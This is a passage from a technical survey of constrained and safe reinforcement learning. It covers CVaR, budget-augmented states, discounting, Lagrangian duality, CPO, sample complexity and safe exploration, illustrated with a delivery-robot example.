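Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. A constraint $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 25$ implies that the average cost is at most 25 and that at most a tenth of episodes exceed 25. It still permits an occasional terrible episode. For example, if the worst tenth consists of one episode with a cost of 100 and nine with a cost of 16, their average is 24.4, which satisfies the constraint. For the robot that averages one wet crossing a day, the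 worst tenth of days average 2.9 crossings.

Tetteh and Fleming measured this tail for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so their average costs were enough to reveal the problem. However, constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, had an average cost of 19 on one task, which was within the limit, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

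Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, some based on CVaR, on two navigation tasks crowded with hazards. Reward fell towards zero while the tail stayed far above the limit. On simulated running and walking robots, by contrast, several methods met the tail limit and kept a high reward, including some that only tightened the limit on the average. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled only where safe, rewarding episodes are common. The 38 navigation runs used one random seed each, so this evidence is preliminary. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports more favourable results for CVaR, with two CVaR methods violating constraints less often than methods that limit the average.

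An average can hide bad runs even when nothing in the environment is random, because it also covers different starting positions. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under a limit on the average safety cost. The agents learned to keep the cost low from some starting positions and to sacrifice safety for performance from others.

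### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues limit the total cost of every run instead. Like the painkiller rule, such a limit depends on the past, so they add the remaining budget $z$ to the state and update it after each step:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{h+1} = \frac{z_h - c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, this subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. Costs are never negative, so once the budget falls below zero, it stays there. The total cost therefore stays within $d$ exactly when $c(s_h,a_h) \le z_h$ at every step. This turns the almost-sure limit on cumulative cost into an almost-sure limit on the cost of each step, with a changing threshold, which is the last of the seven constraints in the table.

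Suppose the robot may never make more than one wet crossing a day. It can go fast until the first wet floor, then must go slow for the rest of the day. It makes $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{19} = 8.8$ fast deliveries a day on average and earns 7.76 per delivery. This strict limit lowers earnings only slightly compared with an average limit of the same size. Ruling out wet crossings altogether lowers them to 6 per delivery.

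| Limit for a day of 20 deliveries | Best average reward per delivery |
|---|---|
| Average of at most one wet crossing | 8.00 |
| Never more than one wet crossing | 7.76 |
| At most a 5% chance of any wet crossing, exact constraint | 6.29 |
| At most a 5% chance of any wet crossing, by the union bound | 6.10 |
| Never a wet crossing | 6.00 |

In training, Sootla and colleagues replace the reward with a penalty whenever the budget is below zero, and any standard algorithm can then learn the task. They prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy has a finite expected penalty, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice the penalty must be finite, which only approximates this. They used a penalty of 200 on the double pendulum. When they raised it to 10,000 or more, some runs had unusually high costs again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

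Sootla and colleagues tested five trained policies on a simpler pendulum task, with 100 runs each, and every run stayed within the budget. Even 500 such runs from a single policy would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. In the more complicated Safety Gym environments, a few runs exceeded the budget. Including the budget in the state also helps performance. Without it, agents on the double pendulum became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. Varying the starting budget during training produced a single policy that works for many limits. The method does not prevent violations during training.

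A per-step limit can also leave the agent in a state with no permitted action. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by assuming that the best policy always stays some margin below the threshold and that the agent can call an emergency stop. The budget also depends on the robot's sensor. If the sensor misses a wet crossing, the budget stays at 1 and the robot keeps going fast.

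### What discounting does to late violations

With a discount factor below 1, the budget formula divides by $\gamma$ at every step, so an unspent budget grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 1 becomes 2.7 after 100 steps without a cost. Later violations therefore count for less. A robot that is certain to fall down the stairs at step 500 has a discounted cost of $0.99^{500} = 0.0066$, well within a limit of 0.05.

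Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value that equals the probability of staying safe until this random end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average, and fewer than 1 per cent reach step 500. This measure suits a task that ends at random, but is a poor fit for a robot that works a fixed shift.

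Designers also need to convert a limit on the frequency of unsafe steps into a limit on discounted cost. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) divides the allowed frequency by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of one unsafe step in ten becomes 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. This assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, an agent that is safe for the first 230 steps and unsafe at every step afterwards has a discounted cost of 9.9. It satisfies the limit with 770 unsafe steps, although the designer meant to allow 100.

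Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens a chance constraint. Without discounting, the union bound requires at most $\delta$ expected unsafe visits, or $\delta/(H+1)$ per step. Suppose the agent satisfies the discounted version of this limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{1}(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right] \le \frac{\delta}{H+1}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^h.$$

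Every visit on the left has a weight of at least $\gamma^H$, the weight of the last step. The undiscounted number of visits is therefore at most the right side divided by $\gamma^H$, and the union bound gives

$$P_\pi(\text{any unsafe visit}) \le \delta + \varepsilon(\gamma), \qquad \varepsilon(\gamma) = \delta\left(\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{-k} - 1\right) \le \frac{\delta H(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^H}.$$

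The error term $\varepsilon(\gamma)$ is zero without discounting and grows quickly with the length of the episode. For an intended limit of 5 per cent, the guarantee becomes:

| Steps in the episode | Discount factor | Guaranteed limit on the chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | None (the bound exceeds 100%) |

Designers can remove the error by tightening the limit in proportion. For 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, they would have to divide the limit by about 2,300, which may leave no policy that is both useful and feasible. Mestres and colleagues still train with a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in their experiments.

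For a task with no fixed end, Paternain and colleagues show that a discounted constraint can guarantee safety up to a chosen step $T_0$. If the expected discounted number of unsafe visits is at most $\gamma^{T_0}\delta$, the agent stays safe through step $T_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To keep the chance of any unsafe visit in 500 steps to at most 5 per cent with $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit must be about 0.0003, and the theorem does not cover later steps. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, define safety over a fixed number of steps because, in some systems, unbounded random disturbances such as Gaussian noise can eventually push the system out of any bounded safe region, whatever the policy.

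## What does a limit on expected cost guarantee once training is finished?

With a limit of 0.05 wet crossings per delivery, the robot can go fast half the time, which just meets the limit and earns 8 instead of the 6 it gets from the slow corridor. This example is small enough to solve by hand. For larger tasks, linear programming gives the best policy exactly, provided the engineer knows the transition probabilities and can list the states. A learning algorithm usually has to work without those probabilities, and its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee often covers an average over all the policies from training, although engineers normally install the last one.

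### The exact solution

A policy's return depends on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because a change at one fork also changes which forks the robot reaches later. The return is simpler in terms of visit frequencies. The visit frequency $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

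Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding up the results gives the return, and the expected cost is a sum of the same kind. The best policy under a limit $d$ therefore solves a linear program, a type of problem for which fast standard software exists. Altman's 1999 book treats this program at length, and Kushwaha and colleagues give a version that differs only in scaling:

$$\begin{aligned}
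\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d, \\
& \sum_{a} x(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s'$. The last condition requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. Without it, the solution could include rewards from states that the robot cannot reach. Normalizing the frequencies in each state gives the policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

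In the corridor example, the robot visits the fork once per delivery, so the frequencies $x_{\text{fast}}$ and $x_{\text{slow}}$ add up to 1. The program maximises $10x_{\text{fast}} + 6x_{\text{slow}}$ subject to $0.1x_{\text{fast}} \le 0.05$. The fast corridor gives more reward, so the robot uses it as often as the limit allows, which is $x_{\text{fast}} = 0.5$.

The best policy for a constrained MDP may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't. In the corridor example, the robot has only two policies that don't randomise. One breaks the limit, and the other earns 2 points less reward than the limit allows. Randomising can therefore be necessary with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect it with problems that have several.

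*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most $K$ states. The proof assumes that each policy without randomness eventually settles into a single group of states, wherever it starts. Under this assumption, a robot that chooses a route at each of a thousand junctions, with one cost limit, would need to randomise at no more than one junction.

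### The price of a unit of cost

The multiplier $\lambda$ puts a price on cost and turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. The Lagrangian is the reward minus the price of any cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches for a given multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. A policy that keeps the limit has $J_C(\pi) - d \le 0$, so the second term of $L$ never subtracts from its reward. Each $g(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any policy that keeps the limit, and the dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

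If the robot goes fast with probability $p$, the Lagrangian is $6 + 4p - \lambda(0.1p - 0.05)$.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Policy with the highest Lagrangian | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 |
| 20 | Always fast | 9 |
| 40 | Every policy | 8 |
| 60 | Always slow | 9 |
| 80 | Always slow | 10 |

The lowest bound is 8, which is what the best safe policy earns, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier of 40 is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed. If the engineer raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot can go fast 60 per cent of the time and earns 8.4, an increase of 40 × 0.01.

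*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. The second requirement is called Slater's condition. The safety margin, $\zeta$, is the limit minus the expected cost of the safest policy, and it is 0.05 in the corridor example.

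For the proof, let $P(d)$ be the best reward under limit $d$, and take the best policies for two different limits. A weighted average of their visit frequencies is also the visit frequency of some policy. That policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the two rewards and the two costs, so it meets the same weighted average of the two limits. The best policy for that averaged limit has at least as much reward. The graph of $P$ is therefore concave, so it never falls below the straight line joining two of its points. For the robot, $P(d)$ equals $6 + 40d$ up to $d = 0.1$ and stays at 10 after that. A straight line can touch such a graph from above at any limit, and the slope of that line is the best multiplier.

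The safety margin keeps the slope finite. The safest policy is one candidate for the maximum in $g$, and comparing its Lagrangian with the best reward gives

$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{P(d) - J(\pi_{\text{safest}})}{\zeta}.$$

For the robot, the bound is (8 − 6) / 0.05 = 40, which is exact. With finitely many states, linear programming theory shows that there is no duality gap even without a margin, but a small margin can still make the Lagrange multiplier very large.

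This result depends on the robot being able to randomise. If it had to commit to one corridor, the best safe reward would be 6 while the lowest bound would still be 8, leaving a gap of 2. A gap can also appear when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which a policy must stay within the cost limit for every transition probability in a range. The gap in this problem is positive and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst-case transition probability can differ between policies, so the worst-case reward and cost of a mixture of policies may not equal the averages of the individual policies' worst-case values.

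### Why the multiplier oscillates

Without a duality gap, an algorithm can look for the right price and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem at each price it tries. Primal-dual methods do this by alternating between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). After each round, they raise the price if the policy exceeded the limit and lower it if the policy stayed below:

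$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the multiplier $\lambda$ reacts. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used version for neural networks, combines this rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. In each round, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and updates $\lambda$ from their average cost. It then estimates how much more reward and cost each action brought than the policy's actions do on average. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the extra cost from the extra reward and makes actions with a high result more likely. Related methods use a different algorithm for the policy or a different rule for the multiplier.

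Suppose the robot always finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, and the step size is 120. An always-fast policy has an expected cost 0.05 above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 6 after each fast round. An always-slow policy has an expected cost 0.05 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 6 after each slow round.

| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
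| 1 to 7 | 0, 6, 12, … , 36 | Always fast | 0.1 |
| 8 | 42 | Always slow | 0 |
| 9 | 36 | Always fast | 0.1 |
| 10 | 42 | Always slow | 0 |

The policy alternates like this for as long as training continues. The robot incurs twice the permitted cost if training stops after round 99, and never uses the fast corridor if it stops after round 100. A smaller step size brings the Lagrange multiplier closer to 40, but the policy still flips from one extreme to the other at 40.

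The average over all rounds does approach the correct solution. The update rule adds $\eta$ times the excess cost to the multiplier $\lambda$ in each round, so after $T$ rounds the average excess is at most $\lambda_{T+1}/(\eta T)$, which shrinks towards zero as long as the multiplier stays bounded. The robot goes fast in 53 of the first 100 rounds, for an average cost of 0.053 and an average reward of 8.12. After 1,000 rounds the average excess has fallen to 0.0003.

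*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the same behaviour in a task with three locations. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two locations and as much time as possible at the third. All policies score equally at the right values of the constraint multipliers, but at any other values the best policy neglects at least one location. In a primal-dual run of 400,000 short episodes, the probability of staying at one location jumped between 0 and 1, although the time spent there averaged one third. The policy only changed about 8,000 episodes after the multiplier crossed the critical value, because the agent first had to relearn its behaviour, and the constraint violation grew in the meantime.

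The robot has to estimate its expected cost from a batch of deliveries, which adds another source of error. In 12 per cent of batches of 20 fast deliveries, no floor is wet, so the penalty weight falls even though the policy is breaking the limit.

### From an average to a single policy

Many proofs for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the engineer has to store every policy from training, and that the limit holds only on average over the random pick, so the policy that runs may violate it badly.

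How often the robot picks a policy affects the people around it. If it picks before each delivery, every delivery has the same risk of 0.05. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) defines a mixture in which the agent picks one policy at the start and follows it forever. In a fleet of 100 robots, about 50 would then always go fast and cross wet floors at twice the permitted rate. The fleet as a whole would meet the limit, but that would not protect a nurse who works beside one of the fast robots.

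Compressing the mixture into one policy is hard. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, and averaging their action probabilities can also produce a policy that behaves differently from the mixture. Suppose one policy accepts every delivery and always goes fast, and the other declines every delivery but would go slow if it ever had one. Picking between them at random gives a robot that accepts half its deliveries and takes all of them fast, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives one that accepts half but takes only half of those fast. A single policy that matches the mixture has to average the visit frequencies, which an algorithm with a large network doesn't have.

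Researchers have found several ways to make the last policy itself converge. One is to add a small reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot goes fast 60 per cent of the time when the Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost) is 36, and 45 per cent of the time when it is 42. Because the robot's behaviour changes gradually with the multiplier, the multiplier can settle at 40, where the robot goes fast half the time. The bonus also encourages random choices where they serve no purpose, so its weight has to be small.

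Earlier proofs for such methods often assumed that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, which is false for a robot that always leaves from the same dock. Lu and colleagues remove this assumption. For finitely many states, their method finds a single policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose expected cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates if the method starts from a sufficiently good policy and updates the policy once for each change to the Lagrange multiplier.

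Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a squared penalty on violations to the usual multiplier term. With the multiplier at 30, the ordinary Lagrangian makes the robot always go fast. Adding a squared penalty of weight 1,000 makes it best to go fast 60 per cent of the time, which is a much smaller violation, and the multiplier then rises towards 40. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), by Lu, Lin and colleagues, proves that the last policy converges to accuracy $\varepsilon$ within order $1/\varepsilon^6$ policy-gradient evaluations. The penalty weight does not have to grow without limit, because the multiplier also penalises violations.

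In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and it continues to raise or lower the multiplier after deployment according to the cost it records. The multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent is over or under its limit. The paper proves that the long-run average cost of each run meets the limit with probability 1, under conditions that include a safety margin. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. With this method, the robot would alternate between corridors without choosing at random. It would also need a working moisture sensor for as long as it operates, whereas a fixed policy needs the sensor only in training.

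### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) estimates how a small policy change would affect both reward and expected cost, then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those that should keep expected cost within the limit. It does not carry a multiplier from round to round.

The estimate uses advantages. The reward advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more reward the agent gets if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the current policy $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ from the start. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is the same for cost. Each update solves

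$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \\
& \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The averages are over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy would take there. The last line keeps the two policies similar by limiting $\bar{D}_{KL}$ to at most $\delta$, where $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ.

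With exact averages, CPO works perfectly in the corridor example. A robot that starts out slow goes fast a little more often after each update, until it reaches one half and stops. Since the delivery has only one decision, the old and new policies face it equally often, and the estimate of the cost contains no error. In longer tasks a new policy reaches different states, and the estimate can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting violation after each update:

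$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\alpha_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha_C$ is the largest magnitude, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The possible excess does not build up across updates, because the algorithm measures the cost again at each update and corrects for any excess.

The bound is loose for long tasks. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\alpha_C = 0.1$. The bound then allows the cost to exceed its limit by 140, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. To bring the excess down to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and training would barely progress. The theorem explains why small steps help, but it does not certify a policy trained with steps of a practical size.

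The algorithm people run also only approximates this update. It replaces the reward and cost with linear estimates and the divergence with a quadratic one, then shortens the proposed step until the estimates from the batch satisfy the constraint. If no permitted change would bring the cost back under the limit, it ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost of being in one, as a safety factor.

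### What deep networks change

The duality theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues show that this costs little if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of $\nu$, the best dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$(B_r + \lambda B_c)\,\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}.$$

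$B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With $B_r = B_c = 1$, $\lambda = 40$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the bound on the loss is 41, and the largest possible return is 100. The loss vanishes as the network improves, but a network error of 1 per cent may still be too large for a useful guarantee.

Many networks are also less flexible than the theorem requires. Paternain and colleagues point out that the usual network for continuous actions outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If the robot should steer left into the fast corridor half the time and right into the slow one half the time, a bell-shaped distribution centred between them will mostly steer it into the wall that separates them. Switching off the randomness at deployment causes a similar problem. If the engineer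 installs only the policy's most likely action, a policy that goes fast 51 per cent of the time will always go fast.

The convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a policy within a fixed error of the best one for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint. Policy-gradient methods for deep networks have no such general guarantee, since they can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. Paternain and colleagues tested how inexact learning affects the duality gap on a grid with a safe and an unsafe bridge, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with a probability of 99 per cent. When a shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero. When the policy was so coarse that it had to treat large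 blocks of the grid alike, the agent could not learn the task.

Even a successful proof of this kind may not bound the constraint violation. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues bounds only the Lagrangian. In the corridor example, with a multiplier of 40, the Lagrangian is exactly 8 for both the always-fast policy and the best safe policy. Vaswani and colleagues bound reward and violation separately, but their result is for a mixture policy and a finite set of states.

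### How many episodes learning takes

With a finite list of states, theorists can say how much experience an agent needs before its final policy is good. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may fall short of the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may lose $\varepsilon$ of reward but may not exceed the limit at all. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that an agent that learns from ordinary episodes needs a number of them of order

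$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ (relaxed)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\text{ (strict)}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\zeta$ the safety margin. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on the desired confidence that training succeeds.

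The following values are for a task with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$. They show how the requirement grows and are not forecasts for a real robot.

| Goal | Safety margin | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of at most 1 | Any | 3.2 million |
| No violation | 2 | 320 million |
| No violation | 0.2 | 32 billion |

Strict feasibility adds a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$ because the agent needs a safety margin, which reduces its reward. To be sure of keeping the limit despite errors in its estimates, the agent has to aim below it by some amount $\Delta$. Each unit of $\Delta$ lowers the reward by $\lambda$, which can be as high as $H/\zeta$. Keeping this loss to at most $\varepsilon/2$ therefore limits $\Delta$ to $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, the value Liu and colleagues use. The agent must then estimate its expected cost to within roughly $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$.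 The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ in the relaxed formula gives the strict one, apart from a constant.

A small margin means even the safest policy barely meets the limit. Suppose the slow corridor is also wet on 4 per cent of deliveries. The margin is then 0.01, and the robot needs about 1,500 slow crossings before an estimate of 0.04 lies two standard errors below the limit of 0.05. If the slow corridor is wet on 4.9 per cent, the margin is 0.001, and the robot needs about 190,000 crossings just to establish that a safe policy exists.

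No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. An ordinary MDP is a constrained MDP whose limit never binds, so the known lower bound of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary problems also applies to relaxed feasibility. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues constructed problems that require on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples, even when the agent has a simulator and can try any action in any state. Liu and colleagues translate this bound to episodes by replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $H$, and note that an agent without a simulator cannot need fewer samples. Wei and colleagues prove that the factor $1/\zeta^2$ is also unavoidable for tasks that never end, where the limit applies to the long-run average cost.

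More constraints make learning harder. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) bound the number of samples needed. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility, so going from one constraint to three multiplies the strict-feasibility bound by 27. They give no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might need fewer samples.

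In relaxed feasibility, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is in the same units as the cost. With a limit of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the always-fast robot counts as a success because its cost of 0.1 does not exceed the limit plus the tolerance. To rule it out, the engineer has to choose a tolerance well below the limit, and a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many episodes.

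Strict feasibility, which these papers also call zero violation, means only that the expected cost is at most $d$, so the robot may still cross wet floors in one delivery out of twenty. Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all its policies from training, some of which may individually exceed the limit. The algorithm also needs $\zeta$ as an input, but $\zeta$ is rarely known beforehand. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2, using a number of extra samples that grows as $1/\zeta^2$.

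### Do trained agents keep the limit?

For deep networks, the evidence has to come from experiments. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method on a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. All three learned the circle-running task described earlier, and the first two also had to collect apples and avoid bombs. Each result is an average over 5 or 10 training runs.

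CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there. The primal-dual method usually met the limit eventually, but its policy often exceeded the limit or became too cautious during training. With the four-legged robot, the method seemed to have settled until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. Running made violations much more rewarding, and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could reduce its reward substantially.

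These results favour CPO, with two reservations. In all but one of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues compared the methods on the cost with the added safety factor rather than the true cost, because that was the quantity the algorithms limited. The primal-dual method also used a constant learning rate for its multiplier, so it might have done better with more tuning.

Newer tests are less encouraging, since most of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation policies exceeded the limit even on average. Stronger theory has not clearly improved results. Lu and colleagues proved that the last policy from their augmented Lagrangian method converges in simpler settings. On the control tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a later collection of test environments, the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which have no such proof.

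An engineer can instead freeze the final policy and measure its cost. This gives a guarantee that does not depend on how training went, as long as the test conditions match those in use and the sensor works. Testing would reveal an always-fast robot within 1,000 deliveries, but smaller violations take longer to detect. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.055 from the limit of 0.05 by two standard errors would take about 8,300 deliveries.

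## Can an agent stay safe while it is still learning?

An engineer can test a finished policy before deploying it, but an agent that learns after deployment has to act before it knows what its actions do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a small problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why no agent can do this safely without prior knowledge or help. The agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

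Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability $p$. If that action leads to Hell, the agent ends up there with probability $p$, and if the other action does, with probability $1-p$. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no method of choosing beats a coin toss in both cases. The agent could avoid Hell if it had a third action that it knew to be harmless, but taking that action would not get it to Heaven.

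Some measures of success do not capture this problem. If regret compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state, an agent in Hell has zero regret, because all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a reference policy that starts from the same initial state and makes its own choices. Over $T$ steps, an agent in Hell has a regret of $T-1$ relative to a policy that went to Heaven.

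Most learning theory assumes that every mistake is recoverable, often because the agent starts afresh in each episode. The delivery robot also starts afresh, so a wet crossing does not end its learning, but trial and error is still bad for the people nearby. Suppose an engineer wants 95 per cent confidence that the fast corridor's risk is below the limit of 0.05. If the risk were exactly 0.05, the robot would make 59 dry crossings in a row with probability $0.95^{59}$, which is just under 5 per cent. The engineer therefore needs 59 crossings without a wet one. At the true risk of 0.1, 59 crossings would include 5.9 wet ones on average, twice what the limit allows. A corridor with a true risk of 0.02, which is within the limit, would still fail the test 70 per cent of the time because at least one crossing would be wet.

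### Starting from a policy that is known to be safe

The robot can keep the limit from its first delivery if it knows that the slow corridor is safe. Even if the fast corridor were always wet, going fast on 5 per cent of deliveries would have an average cost of only 0.05. These few crossings provide data, and as the data rule out the worst possibilities, the robot can go fast more often. If $w$ of $n$ fast crossings were wet, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the risk that holds with 95 per cent confidence:

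$$U = \frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The robot may then go fast on a share $0.05/U$ of its deliveries.

| Fast crossings so far | Wet ones | Upper bound on the risk | Permitted share of fast deliveries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 6.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 22% | 6.90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.14 | 36% | 7.44 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 45% | 7.78 |

Pessimism means acting on the highest cost still consistent with the data. The share approaches the ideal 50 per cent from below, so the robot gives up some reward during learning but does not exceed the limit. A robot that checks its bound after every delivery needs a slightly wider margin, because it has more chances to be wrong.

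Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, extend this idea to tasks with many states and unknown transition probabilities. Their algorithm starts with a safe baseline policy and its expected cost $d_b$, which must be below the limit $d$. Before each episode, it estimates costs and rewards from the data and adjusts both for uncertainty. Written for rewards instead of the losses that the paper minimises, the adjusted values are

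$$\begin{aligned}
\bar c(s,a) &= \hat c(s,a) + \beta(s,a) + H\beta^P(s,a), \\
\bar r(s,a) &= \hat r(s,a) + \frac{3H}{d-d_b}\,\beta(s,a) + \frac{H^2}{d-d_b}\,\beta^P(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

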